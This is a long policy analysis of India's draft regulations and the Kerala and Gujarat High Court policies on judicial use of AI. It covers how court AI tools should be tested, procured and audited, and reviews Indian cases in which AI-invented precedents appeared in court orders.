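Regulation 20(1)(c) allows AI output on adjudication and sentencing if a human is in the loop. The output is advisory, and the judge must give it "independent judicial evaluation". The wording would allow a court to require that the judge form a provisional view before opening the AI's recommendation. It would also allow the judge to read the recommendation first and check it for errors, which is faster and so more tempting to an overloaded judge. An AI system could therefore propose a sentence with full reasons, and the judge could adopt it word for word after evaluating it.

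One further limit is Regulation 16, which forbids tools that predict the outcome of disputes. "The court will probably refuse bail" is clearly a prediction, while "bail should be refused" looks like advice. But a language model trained on thousands of past orders may produce both sentences in much the same way, so a vendor could turn a banned product into a permitted one by rewording its output.

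### The flat ban on risk scoring

Regulation 20(1)(d) does not qualify its ban with "alone" or "solely", so courts may not use AI for risk scoring at all, whether to assess flight risk, the risk of reoffending, eligibility for bail or the credibility of a witness. An Indian court could not lawfully use the predictive model that Kleinberg and colleagues tested on New York bail decisions, even if it reduced jailing by as much as they estimated.

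A draft order can influence a judge more than a flight-risk score, because it supplies the conclusion, the reasons and the wording, while the score is only one number to weigh. Limiting AI's influence is therefore probably not why the drafters were strictest about scores. More likely, they object to treating an accused person according to how others with similar records behaved, and to using a score that the person would find difficult to contest. These are respectable reasons for a ban, but they have little to do with whether a human stays in control.

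Under Regulation 20(1)(f), no AI system may "predict, profile, or infer" the future conduct of an accused person. Contested bail decisions often depend on whether the accused will flee, threaten witnesses or tamper with evidence. AI could hardly draft that part of a bail order without inferring future conduct, though it could draft a ruling on a property boundary without doing so.

The ban on opaque systems in regulation 20(1)(e) might be broader still, because it covers any unexplainable AI system in a process that may materially affect someone's rights or liberty. The draft treats a system as explainable if it can explain its reasoning on request in terms a non-specialist can follow. A language model can always produce such an explanation, but as Posner objected, nothing guarantees that it is true. If courts insist on true explanations, they may have to stop using language models for research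 in bail cases. The absolute prohibition will exclude very little if courts accept plausible explanations. They will probably choose this lenient reading, since the draft expressly permits AI legal research.

### The presumption in favour of adoption

Regulation 16 directs every court to "actively seek opportunities" to deploy AI that demonstrably improves access to justice, reduces delays or makes administration more efficient. The presumption favours responsible adoption unless someone proves otherwise. An authority that refuses a tool must record its reasons, and any restriction must go no further than the concern requires. Regulation 17, titled "Innovation over Restraint", encourages adoption when all else is equal.

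The drafters base their case on efficiency, delay and access, and India's backlog makes it a serious one. A decent argument about incentives also supports it, though the draft does not spell it out. A committee that approves a bad tool risks a scandal, but if it rejects a good one, the litigants who wait longer will never know that the tool could have helped them. Requiring the committee to give reasons for a refusal corrects some of this bias toward rejection.

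Refusing to approve AI tools may also fail to keep AI out of courts, because a judge without an approved tool can use an unapproved one on a phone. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, cite a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of the judges who responded used ChatGPT or similar tools for work, while only 9% had received any training or information about AI.

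Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R nonetheless want the Court to delete regulation 16. They argue that whoever proposes a high-risk technology should first show it is necessary, and note that the EU's AI Act classes software that helps judges research facts and law as high-risk. They think the Court has confused rules on how to use AI with an instruction to use it, without first studying what judges already do. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association also urged caution in deploying AI, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

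One of their objections probably goes too far. They read regulation 16 as requiring a judicial officer who declines to use AI to explain why in writing. But the regulation refers to a "refusal to permit" a tool, which sounds like a decision about what other people may use. Regulation 40, which lets a supervising officer reject any output, doesn't mention written reasons. Still, a nervous district judge could easily read regulation 16 their way. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence saying that no judge has to use AI.

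As written, the presumption does not conflict with human primacy. Regulation 4 determines who decides the case, while regulation 16 covers which tools the court adopts and forbids AI from replacing human decision-makers. A conflict is more likely in practice, because a High Court with a duty to find uses for AI may start to treat a district judge who avoids it as slow or old-fashioned. The draft also requires the same written reasons from an officer who skips verification as from an authority that turns down a tool. If human judgment comes first, skipping verification should be harder than turning down a tool.

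A presumption in favour of using AI would keep most of its benefit if it covered only administrative tools. It makes sense to ask a registrar why the court still calculates fees by hand. But whoever wants to introduce a tool that summarises bail files should have to justify it, as regulation 12 already suggests.

### Kerala and Gujarat draw the line elsewhere

The Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 bars judges from using AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgement under any circumstances", as quoted by NDTV. The ban is not limited to using AI "alone or solely", so it applies even if a judge reviews the AI's finding. According to *Bench and Bot* (Jhalnia, 2025), the policy permits approved tools for administrative help, legal research, transcription, translation and summaries of case records.

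The words "arrive at" weaken the policy's ban, because a judge who decides to refuse bail and then asks a tool to write the reasons has not used AI to arrive at the order. Other parts of the policy probably prevent this, since drafting is not a permitted use and AI may not substitute for legal reasoning. Summaries are a bigger gap. The policy allows them, and a summary can lead a judge to a finding without stating one.

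Kerala's policy has stronger rules on record-keeping. Bar & Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports that courts must log every use of AI, including which tool they used and how a person verified the output. An appeal court could find such a log useful. But Jhalnia points out that the policy binds only the district judiciary and its staff. If a district judge refuses bail, the accused can apply to the High Court, where the policy does not apply.

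Gujarat's High Court unveiled a harsher policy on 4 April 2026, according to ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026). Its Chief Justice, Sunita Agarwal, later said that the aim was to protect public trust and not to prohibit AI, as LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026) reported. The full text, which TaxGuru reproduces, departs from the national draft in three important ways:

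- **Judgments.** AI may not write or substantially compose a judgment, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". For this task, Gujarat rejects human review as a sufficient safeguard.
- **Evidence.** AI may not sort evidence, assess credibility, filter material for relevance or summarise testimony.
- **Summaries.** An officer who relies on an AI summary of any other document must first read the original.

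The Gujarat policy is inconsistent about which tasks AI may do. Its introduction confines AI to distributing work among judges and researching law, but clause 7 also allows translation, transcription, polishing the language of draft judgments and generating a judgment's outline. Clause 7 permits AI for "statutory interpretation", while clause 8 bars it, "directly or indirectly", from any aspect of applying the law. Clause 8 prevails where the two conflict, and a judge who read "indirectly" literally could not use AI for research at all.

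Clause 8 also bars using AI to "substantially influence" any finding or operative order. This rule depends on how the output affects the decision, whereas most rules in the three texts depend on what task the software performs. A bail application shows why someone might want such a rule.

### A bail application, step by step

Suppose Manas, a 24-year-old mill worker from Odisha, is in jail in Surat, Gujarat, accused of joining a street attack. The file has 180 pages, and the main witness gave a statement in Odia, a language the judge does not read. It helps Manas that he went to the police himself the next morning and that an earlier assault case against him ended in acquittal.

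The three sets of rules treat the work on his application as follows.

| Step | Draft Regulations | Kerala | Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Allowed; a person checks it against the original | Allowed; a qualified translator or judge verifies it | Allowed; someone competent in the source language verifies it |
| Transcription | Allowed; a designated officer certifies it | Allowed; compulsory for depositions | Allowed; a judicial officer reviews and certifies it |
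| Summary | Allowed; reasonable care | Allowed with an approved tool | No summaries of testimony; for other documents, the officer reads the original |
| Legal research | Allowed; reasonable care | Allowed; the judge verifies citations | Allowed; an officer checks the full text of each source |
| Draft order | Separate approval; advisory only; no inference about future conduct | Not a permitted use | Barred, apart from an outline and language edits |

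**Translation.** The main issue in the case is Manas's part in the attack. The witness used a phrase that could mean either that Manas was standing near the attackers or that he was on their side. The translation software has to choose one meaning, and it writes that he "was with them". A human translator who checks the sentence may well approve it because the translation is defensible, but the judge never learns that the original was ambiguous.

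**Transcription.** At the hearing, the prosecutor concedes that Manas has not missed a court date, and the software drops the "not". This is the easiest error to catch if the certifying officer was in the room or listens to the recording. An officer who only reads the transcript may miss it because the sentence still reads normally.

The two-page summary lists the allegation, the injuries and the earlier assault case, but leaves out the acquittal and the fact that Manas went to the police. Every sentence in it is true, so an officer who checks each one against the file will find nothing wrong. The officer has to read the whole file to notice what is missing, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save. Under Gujarat's rule, the officer spends that time anyway. The national draft does not make clear whether reasonable care requires checking for omissions.

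**Legal research.** The judge asks for precedents on bail for a man with a previous assault case. The tool returns five real judgments and describes them correctly. In four of them, the court refused bail. The man had come forward voluntarily, but the summary left this out, so nobody asked for cases where the accused had done the same. Checking the citations would not reveal the omission, because they are all correct.

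Under the national draft, an approved tool drafting an order could set out the facts and the law but could not infer that Manas will abscond. In Gujarat, it could produce only an outline of the order, perhaps with headings for the gravity of the offence, the criminal record and the risk of flight. If the outline has no heading for how long Manas has already spent in jail, the judge may not think to discuss it.

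The judge then reads everything, thinks it over and refuses bail in good faith. A human decided the case, and every output except the transcript could have passed a competent check.

The faults can also accumulate. Suppose that translation, transcription, summary and research each get everything important right in 97% of files, and that their errors are independent. The share of files with no important fault at any step is then:

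0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

So roughly one file in nine reaches the judge with an important fault, although a committee assessing each tool separately would have seen an error rate of only 3%. The errors would not be fully independent, because the bad summary in Manas's case also spoiled the research.

Translators, stenographers and clerks made all these mistakes long before courts had AI. An accused person's best protection is a lawyer who knows the file and can point out, for example, that her client went to the police himself. This protection is weakest for people with overworked lawyers or none, so a poor summary is most likely to hurt them.

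Regulation 43 of the national draft would help a little. It requires courts to tell the parties when AI materially assists with document analysis that may affect the proceedings, but it does not give them a right to see the output. If Manas's lawyer received the summary the day before the hearing, she could spot the omission in minutes without taking any of the judge's time.

### Defining "assistive" by task or by effect

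A list of permitted tasks is easy to apply because the judge knows in advance that translation is allowed and risk scoring is not, and an inspector can check whether the court complied. But the list cannot guarantee that a permitted tool only assists the judge. The same summarising tool might make no difference in an undisputed adjournment but determine whether Manas stays in jail.

Gujarat's "substantially influence" rule comes closer to the real concern but is hard for judges to apply. Research that influences no finding is useless, so judges need to distinguish proper influence from improper influence, and the policy gives no method for doing so. The war crimes experiment also suggests that judges may not notice the influence.

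A court could still measure influence across many decisions. It could give an old bail file to 200 judges, with one summary for half of them and a different one for the rest. An officer would have to be willing to approve both summaries as accurate. The tool's influence would be:

influence = | P(bail given summary A) − P(bail given summary B) |

If 60% of the judges granted bail with the first summary and 45% with the second, the choice of summary changed the grant rate by 15 percentage points. It would be hard to call that tool merely assistive in bail cases, even if the regulations do. The draft's testing rules list accuracy, reliability and fairness among the things to evaluate, but not the effect on judges' decisions.

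In daily work, courts will have to go by task, since no judge can run an experiment before each hearing. The task could set the minimum check, and higher stakes could require a stricter one, as regulation 12 suggests. For bail, a sensible extra rule would require the order to cite the page of the original file for every fact it relies on. The judge would then have to open the file, and an appeal court could see where each finding came from. The rule would not alert the judge to Manas's visit to the police, because judges cannot cite facts they never saw, so someone would still have to read all 180 pages.

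## Testing, approving and buying a tool

The more often the summarising tool leaves out something important, the more carefully someone has to read those 180 pages. A judge cannot learn how often this happens from one file, but the court can find out by running the tool on several hundred files before letting judges use it. The approval procedure in the Draft Regulations allows such a test but does not require one.

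### Who approves a tool

A High Court's AI Committee approves tools for that court and the courts below it. The committee has at least three judges and is supported by the AI Secretariat, an office under a district judge. The Apex Body, a new national body that also sets minimum standards for every court, approves tools for the Supreme Court. The text from the Supreme Court of India also gives the Apex Body a general power to approve court AI systems, but it does not specify whether a High Court needs that approval as well as its own committee's.

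The Apex Body has at least twelve members, six of them judges. The others include experts in finance and cybersecurity, an official from the IT ministry and the National Judicial Academy's professor of AI. The professor is probably the only member who has measured a program's error rate, but the body can call on a Technical Committee of AI researchers.

Two of the Apex Body's other committees have instructions to "innovate, develop and deploy" AI tools. In *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a submission from a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University, Mishra, Narain and colleagues object that the same hierarchy would then approve and audit its own products. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, writing for the Alternative Law Forum, a legal rights group, worry more about private suppliers. They expect multinational technology companies to provide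 most of the tools, and want public institutions to build them instead. Both groups could get what they want if public engineers built the tools and somebody else tested them.

The AI Secretariat can approve simple administrative tools through a faster route, within thirty days, if they use no personal data of the parties, do not affect adjudication and are "functionally similar" to an approved tool. Mishra and colleagues object that generative tools keep changing, so a tool that is similar when approved may not stay similar. Even if neither changes, two programs that flag defects in petitions can have very different error rates.

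### Impact assessment and isolated testing

Regulation 35 requires a Technical and Ethical Impact Assessment before any approval. It must cover how the system works, what data trained it, its security, the risks of bias, error and hallucination, and the arrangements for explanation, human review and redress. The authority has six months after the rules take effect to prescribe a standard form. The regulation refers to "submission", so presumably the vendor or the office that wants the tool writes the assessment. The assessment only has to evaluate the risk of error, so a few paragraphs asserting that the risk is low, with no measured error rate, might be enough.

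Regulation 36, on "Controlled Environment Testing", covers how a tool is measured. The court runs the tool for a limited period on a system isolated from its live one, and records its accuracy, reliability, fairness, explainability, security and compatibility. The authority must consider the results before deploying the tool, and nobody may use the test outputs in a real case. A court could do this fairly cheaply with closed files that its staff already know well. Under the regulation, the authority "may, in suitable cases" order the test, but it should be required to do so for a tool that summarises bail files.

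Mishra and colleagues see a contradiction in regulation 36, because a real-life trial is meant to show how a tool performs under working conditions, which always carries some risk. The regulation does not guarantee a real-life trial, but they are right that an isolated test leaves a lot out. Such a test can measure how often transcription software drops the word "not", but not whether the certifying officer notices the error at the end of a long day.

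Finding that out requires a pilot in a working court. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want pilots in a few courts, followed by an independent impact assessment that the court publishes. The safest order is probably an isolated test, then a small pilot, then an assessment that uses the results of both. The draft allows this order but does not require it. Regulation 56 even lets a Chief Justice relax the compulsory assessment, as long as the reasons are recorded and the general principles still hold.

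### What a test should measure

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studied the AI rules of the New York court system and found that they repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured. Williams argues that a court needs to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. The chance of being caught matters as much as the error rate:

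errors that reach the judge = error rate × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

Suppose one research tool cites a nonexistent case in 10% of its answers, and reviewers catch 95% of these errors because they can't find the case when they look it up. Another tool omits an important precedent in only 2% of its answers, but reviewers catch only 10% of these omissions. Errors remain after review in 0.5% of the first tool's answers and 1.8% of the second's, so the tool that makes fewer errors leaves more of them uncaught.

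**Transcription.** Engineers usually report the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Word error rate gives every mistake the same weight, however serious. In a 2,000-word deposition, dropping the "not" from "he has not missed a court date" adds only 0.05 percentage points to the rate, while forty harmless misspellings of "okay" add two points. A court should therefore count mistakes in names, numbers, dates, negations and speakers separately. It should test the software on recordings from its own courtrooms, including ceiling fan noise, interruptions and witnesses who switch languages mid-sentence. A stenographer should transcribe the same recordings so that the court can compare the software with its realistic alternative, a person who also makes mistakes.

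**Translation** is harder to score because a sentence can have several good translations. Automatic scores often count the words a translation shares with a reference version, and Williams warns that this can mislead in legal work. For example, the Supreme Court admits many appeals with the words "leave granted", where "leave" means permission. If a program picks the other meaning, a Hindi reader would read that the court had approved a holiday, but the score would fall only slightly because only a word or two would be wrong. It would be better to have two bilingual lawyers mark each passage for changes of meaning. The passages should include ambiguous ones, like the Odia phrase in Manas's case, and the program should fail if it picks one meaning without warning the reader.

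Each language and each direction of translation also needs its own test result. A program that translates English judgments well into Hindi may do badly with spoken Odia, which probably appears much less often in its training text.

Testing a **legal research** tool should involve more than counting invented cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a test should check whether the cited authority supports the claim and fits the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. An Indian test should therefore include questions for which the best-matching judgment cites the old criminal procedure code or has since been overruled by a higher court.

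The test should also look for omissions:

recall = relevant precedents the tool found ÷ relevant precedents that exist

A lawyer has to compile the list of relevant precedents by hand, but in a test, unlike in daily use, only once for each question. The tester can then reuse the question for every later tool until the law changes. The tester should also count unanswered questions separately, because a tool that answered nothing would make no errors.

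### Error rates measured so far

Mishra and colleagues complain that the judiciary has published no assessment of the error rates of its existing tools, including SUVAS and SUPACE. The best-known measurements of legal research tools come from the United States and are already old.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. They registered their method in advance so that they could not adjust it to suit the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free (*Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). In an earlier test, general-purpose models had hallucinated at least 58% of the time. Adding a search engine therefore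 helped a great deal, but a judge using one of these products would still have received a bad answer to at least one question in six.

Vendors have replaced the underlying models since then, and some of the products have probably improved, but the newer evidence is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that citation hallucinations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is itself a year old now, and a model's record without a legal database is weak evidence about a research product that has one. Williams describes a more favourable study of contract law, in which law professors generally preferred AI answers to those of other professors. But they judged which answer was better for students, which is different from checking whether it was correct.

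Could a second AI system find the errors? Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found (recall) with the share of alarms that were correct (precision), was only 55.0%. If both are overall figures, they imply the precision:

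0.55 = 2 × precision × 0.844 ÷ (precision + 0.844), so precision ≈ 0.41

About six in ten alarms were therefore false. GPT-5 also took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Williams notes that the models in this study reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misdescribed rulings. Invented cases are also the easiest errors for a person to find, so a court cannot yet rely on models like these to mark its tests. Newer models may well do better, and a court could use the same method to check.

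An Indian court should not rely on any of these figures when choosing a tool. They come from English-language questions about American law, and Williams adds that the studies' methods differ too much for their results to be compared. The court will have to run its own test and decide how large to make it.

### How many test items are enough

Suppose a tool answers every question in a test correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any error rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the solution of:

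(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Items tested, all correct | Error rate could still be about | Faulty items in 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The Allahabad High Court alone has put more than 100,000 judgments into Hindi. If a program had translated all of them after a flawless test on 300, about 1,000 could still contain a serious mistake. A committee that watches a vendor's demonstration with ten perfect answers has learned only that the error rate is probably below about 26%. (The shortcut would give 30%, because it is less accurate for very small tests.)

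Most tests will find some errors, and the true error rate is then less certain than people tend to expect. Six errors in 300 items suggest a rate of 2%, but the result is consistent with anything from about 0.7% to 4.3%. To reliably distinguish a tool with a 3% error rate from one with a 1% rate, a court would need to test each on about 770 items. A purchasing committee that prefers a tool with four errors in 300 to one with seven may be relying on a difference due to chance.

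These calculations only work if the items are a random sample of the work the tool will do. If the vendor picks the files, the result means very little. Three hundred questions about 10 files also provide far less evidence than 300 questions about 300 files, because one badly scanned file can spoil 30 answers. Each language needs its own sample, so testing a translation program in the 18 languages of the Supreme Court's judgments would take 5,400 items at 300 per language. The court should keep some items secret, or the vendor could adjust the tool to pass the test.

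Williams doubts that this kind of statistics works for generated text. Lawyers have long used software to sort fixed collections of documents into relevant and irrelevant, and courts accept its measured error rates. Williams argues that a generated document is a single piece of writing, so a judgment about one does not carry over to the next. This is true of any single document, but a court can still mark 300 summaries as adequate or inadequate and estimate how often the tool fails on files of that kind. Magesh and colleagues did much the same with research answers, and Williams also wants failure rates for each task.

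A better objection is that testing takes too much time. If a lawyer needs two hours to prepare and mark each research question, a 300-question test takes 600 hours. That is far too much for a district judge, and Williams rightly complains that court rules leave such testing to the people least able to do it. But the work comes to less than two minutes per judge when spread over India's roughly 23,000 sitting judges. The draft's proposed research centre, CoRE-AI, could run the test once for the whole country, since its duties include evaluating tools and keeping a central record of the results. High Courts could then add smaller tests in their own languages.

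### Whether a language model can explain itself

A tool that passes accuracy tests must also be explainable. A language model can easily generate reasons that a non-specialist can follow, but they may not be the real reasons for its output.

A court could test whether the reason a tool gives for a result actually affected that result. Suppose a research tool lists a bail judgment first and explains that the accused in that case had gone to the police voluntarily, as Manas did. The tester removes Manas's visit to the police from the question and runs the search again. If the same judgment still comes first, the stated reason probably did not matter much. A few hundred such tests would give an error rate for the tool's explanations, just as a court can measure one for its answers. No version of the draft's definition requires these tests, because the definition covers only whether an explanation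 is understandable and available on request.

Other parts of the draft suggest that more was intended. The draft defines a "Black Box" as a system, typically built with deep learning, whose decisions nobody can explain by identifiable rules or factors, which describes every large language model. Regulation 7(3) allows opaque systems under heightened scrutiny and only restricts them in high-risk work, but regulation 20(1)(e) bans them outright where rights are at stake.

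The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, calls this a contradiction. According to LiveLaw, it argues that current AI systems cannot genuinely explain their outputs, and it wants a clear ban on black-box systems in high-risk judicial work. It also considers it unrealistic to hold judges responsible for reasoning that nobody can follow. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) goes further.

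The article advises against using generative tools in law until hallucination and overreliance are completely solved, which its author considers impossible. Clerks and stenographers also make mistakes, so they could not meet that standard either.

Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R object that the draft promises explanations only "where appropriate" and gives litigants no right to one. They also cite evidence that complex models are often more accurate than simpler ones whose workings people can follow, so a court may have to choose between accuracy and explanation. The right choice depends on the task. Accuracy should take priority for translation, because a bilingual lawyer can check the result against the original without knowing how the program made it. A judge has no original to check a recommended criminal sentence against, and has little reason to give the recommendation any weight without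 being able to find out what produced it.

Research tools fall in between, and a more modest kind of explanation would be enough for them. Gultekin-Várkonyi discusses work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check. Linking each statement to the paragraph that supports it makes checking easier. The link gives readers a reason to believe the statement, though it doesn't explain how the model produced it, and a tester can count how often the linked paragraph supports the claim. A language model with a good search engine could meet this requirement. If the drafters want this kind of explanation, they should write it into the definition. Mishra and colleagues also propose that the rules adopt a recognised technical standard and name who applies it.

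### Contracts with vendors

Regulation 46 requires written approval before any private entity provides AI services to a court. The definition of a private entity includes trusts and societies, so it should cover nonprofits such as Adalat AI. Every contract must specify who owns the court's data and the tool's outputs, and must forbid the vendor from retraining its models on that data without written permission. It must also allow the AI Secretariat to inspect the system, require sensitive data to stay on court premises or a sovereign cloud, and protect the court against claims for defects.

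Many vendors may be unable to meet the compulsory term that requires complete technical documentation of the system's architecture and training data. A small company that builds its product on another firm's closed model does not have this information, and even developers who let anyone download their models rarely disclose all the training data. Vendors that cannot supply the documentation will be in breach of the contract as soon as they sign it. Unless courts ignore the breach, they will have to build their own models or do without most of the current ones.

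The list has no term on accuracy. A court could add a maximum error rate for each task, measured on its own test items, and reserve the right to end the contract if the tool exceeds it. It should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the underlying model. Williams notes that models change continuously, and sometimes behave differently under the same name, so test results from January may no longer apply in June. The court would then repeat the test before accepting the new version.

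Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R object that regulation 46 leaves courts and suppliers to negotiate who is liable for harm. Two High Courts could agree to different terms with the same supplier, and the public might never see either contract. The compulsory indemnity protects the court but does not protect a prisoner who stayed in jail because of a faulty summary. A published, standard national contract would remove much of this problem, and a large court system has the bargaining power to insist on one.

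### The register and the yearly audit

Regulation 37 requires a court to enter each tool it approves in an AI Register, with the tool's purpose, vendor, approval date and conditions. The register must also hold the impact assessments, audit results and any incidents. But publication on the court's website is "subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security", and a cautious registrar could use those grounds to withhold almost everything.

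Regulation 45 partly makes up for this by requiring High Courts and tribunals to publish a yearly report summarising their AI systems, audit outcomes and incidents, with no such exception. Neither document has to include an error rate. A defence lawyer would benefit most from a one-line entry giving the tool's version, the date and size of its last test, and the number of serious errors.

Regulation 38 requires technical, legal and ethical audits at least once a year. They must take place "in-house", and nobody may share source code, algorithms or datasets with a third party for an audit outside the court's premises. The draft gives no reason, but the obvious one is confidentiality. Court files contain the names of rape victims, sealed evidence and trade secrets, and an attacker could use the source code to look for weaknesses.

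Mishra and colleagues reply that an internal audit does not keep the data in-house, because many AI systems run on outside cloud services. They want courts to host their tools on infrastructure under sovereign control and to admit independent auditors who sign confidentiality agreements and have no conflicts of interest. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R doubt that the AI Secretariat will have the expertise to evaluate complex private systems, especially opaque foreign ones. A court that has made a tool compulsory will also be embarrassed to report that the tool works badly.

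The case for outside auditors seems stronger, mainly because measuring accuracy requires little confidential material. An outside team could write 300 fictional bail files, run them through the tool and count the omissions without seeing a real litigant's name or the tool's code. Williams cites research showing that such tests miss some faults that can be found only by examining the model's internal workings. An outside expert could do that inspection on court premises. The ban on sharing code covers only audits elsewhere, so this may already be lawful if "in-house" refers to where the audit happens and not to who employs the auditor. The drafters should say which they mean.

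### Tools already in use

Under regulation 41, the AI Secretariat has a year from the start of the rules to review existing tools. Courts may keep using the tools in the meantime, and if one fails the review, the authority decides what to do about it. Each Chief Justice chooses when the rules start, so Kerala's trial courts could go on using compulsory transcription software for years before a national review, although Kerala's own policy would still apply.

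The review is also limited to compliance with the regulations. Mishra and colleagues want an independent evaluation of whether each tool works, which the judiciary would have to publish to keep using the tool. SCAORA wants immediate audits of SUPACE, SUVAS, the transcription service, AI-assisted filing and SuSahayak, another of the Supreme Court's AI tools. It has also asked for a phased rollout, with no AI in functions that directly affect litigants' rights until adequate safeguards exist, as Choudhury reports in *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*.

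If the courts switched everything off until the audits finished, people who read only Hindi or Odia would lose access to new translations. But the courts can test the tools they already use without waiting for the regulations. They have tens of thousands of translated judgments, and two bilingual lawyers could start checking a random sample of 300 now.

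## How invented precedents reached judgments, and who answers for them

Until courts run such checks, they will mostly learn about AI errors from litigants. In every case below where a court relied on an invented precedent, the losing side found the problem by looking up the authorities cited against it.

### A trial judge's first use of an AI tool

*Gummadi Usha Rani* began as a land dispute in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh, where the plaintiffs sued for an injunction in 2019. The trial court appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property and reports back, to find out whether the disputed land lay inside a plot the first defendant had bought in 1989. The defendants wanted the report struck out, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had ignored the High Court's instruction to bring a surveyor.

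In August 2025 the trial judge refused, reasoning that the report was only one piece of evidence and that the defendants could challenge it at trial. She cited four decisions in support, none of which exists. One is dated 1071, about nine centuries before the law report cited for it began publication.

The defendants went to the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which asked the judge to explain. Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari records her answer in *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time and believed the references it displayed were genuine. After the High Court's query, she searched law journals and official databases but could not find them. She said she had not meant to misquote anything and would be more careful in future.

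This judge trusted the tool even though she had no experience with it, so automation bias can set in without a long run of good answers.

Tilhari accepted her explanation and still ruled against the defendants. In his view, citing nonexistent cases does not invalidate an order if the judge stated and applied the law correctly, and the High Court should step in only if the invented cases led the judge to misstate or misapply it. He found two genuine Supreme Court rulings that, like the trial judge, treat a commissioner's report as evidence, which the parties may contest and the court may reject. He therefore left her order in place on 21 January 2026.

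Five weeks later, in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe of the Supreme Court of India wrote that the case concerned them because of the process, not the decision on the merits. They declared that basing a decision on invented judgments is misconduct, not just an error, and that legal consequences would follow. In the meantime, they barred the trial court from proceeding based on the commissioner's report. They also sought the views of the government's two most senior law officers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers.

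The last hearing covered by the press was on 5 May. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* that the judges asked the Bar Council to form an expert committee but made no formal order. They also asked who is responsible when research on the judge's side produces the invented case. The Court listed the matter for 26 May, and there have been no reports of a final decision since. Shrivastava describes the four judgments as "cited by a litigant", but the trial judge, whose account is better evidence, said they came from her tool.

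At the same hearing, the judges blamed hallucinations partly on India's lack of a sovereign language model and on the possible use of open-source algorithms. This explanation is doubtful, because closed commercial models also invent citations, and a state-owned model would still write by picking likely words. Better access to Indian judgments would help, whoever owned the model.

### Six authorities in an insolvency order

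The same two judges answered the main legal question on 2 July in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had lent money to a company whose debts Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed. When the borrower defaulted, the bank applied to the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to start insolvency proceedings against Essel, and the tribunal agreed in August 2024.

Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring had moved the liability to another company and that a 2017 loan letter had ended the guarantee by not mentioning it. The appellate tribunal rejected both arguments in September 2025, and its decision repeated the first tribunal's list of six Supreme Court authorities. When the case reached the Supreme Court of India, Singh's lawyer said the authorities were fake, and the court then looked up each one.

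| Authority as the tribunal cited it | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* (2019) | Citation does not exist |
| *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications* (2021) | Citation does not exist |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* (2022) | Citation does not exist |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* (2015) | Citation correct, quoted paragraph invented |
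| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* (2018) | Citation correct, quoted paragraph invented |
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* (2020) | Citation belongs to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*, and the quoted paragraph is invented |

Searching a legal database for the six citations would have revealed problems with four of them. The other two lead to genuine judgments, and a reader would find the fault only by looking for the quoted paragraph. *Phantom Precedents*, a piece on the student-edited legal blog Law and Other Things, reports that the Delhi High Court encountered a citation like these two in September 2025.

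The bank filed an affidavit denying that its lawyers had cited the cases listed in the order and stating that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The tribunal's own account is missing. The Andhra Pradesh High Court had asked its trial judge for a report, but the Supreme Court mentions no such request to the tribunal in its judgment. The Court treats the material as AI-generated without identifying a tool or the person who used it.

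The appellate tribunal's reason for not opening the precedents is easier to guess. Clause 8 of the guarantee provided that no amalgamation would end it, which gave the tribunal a separate ground for its decision. Once the contract seemed to settle the matter, checking the precedents may have seemed unnecessary.

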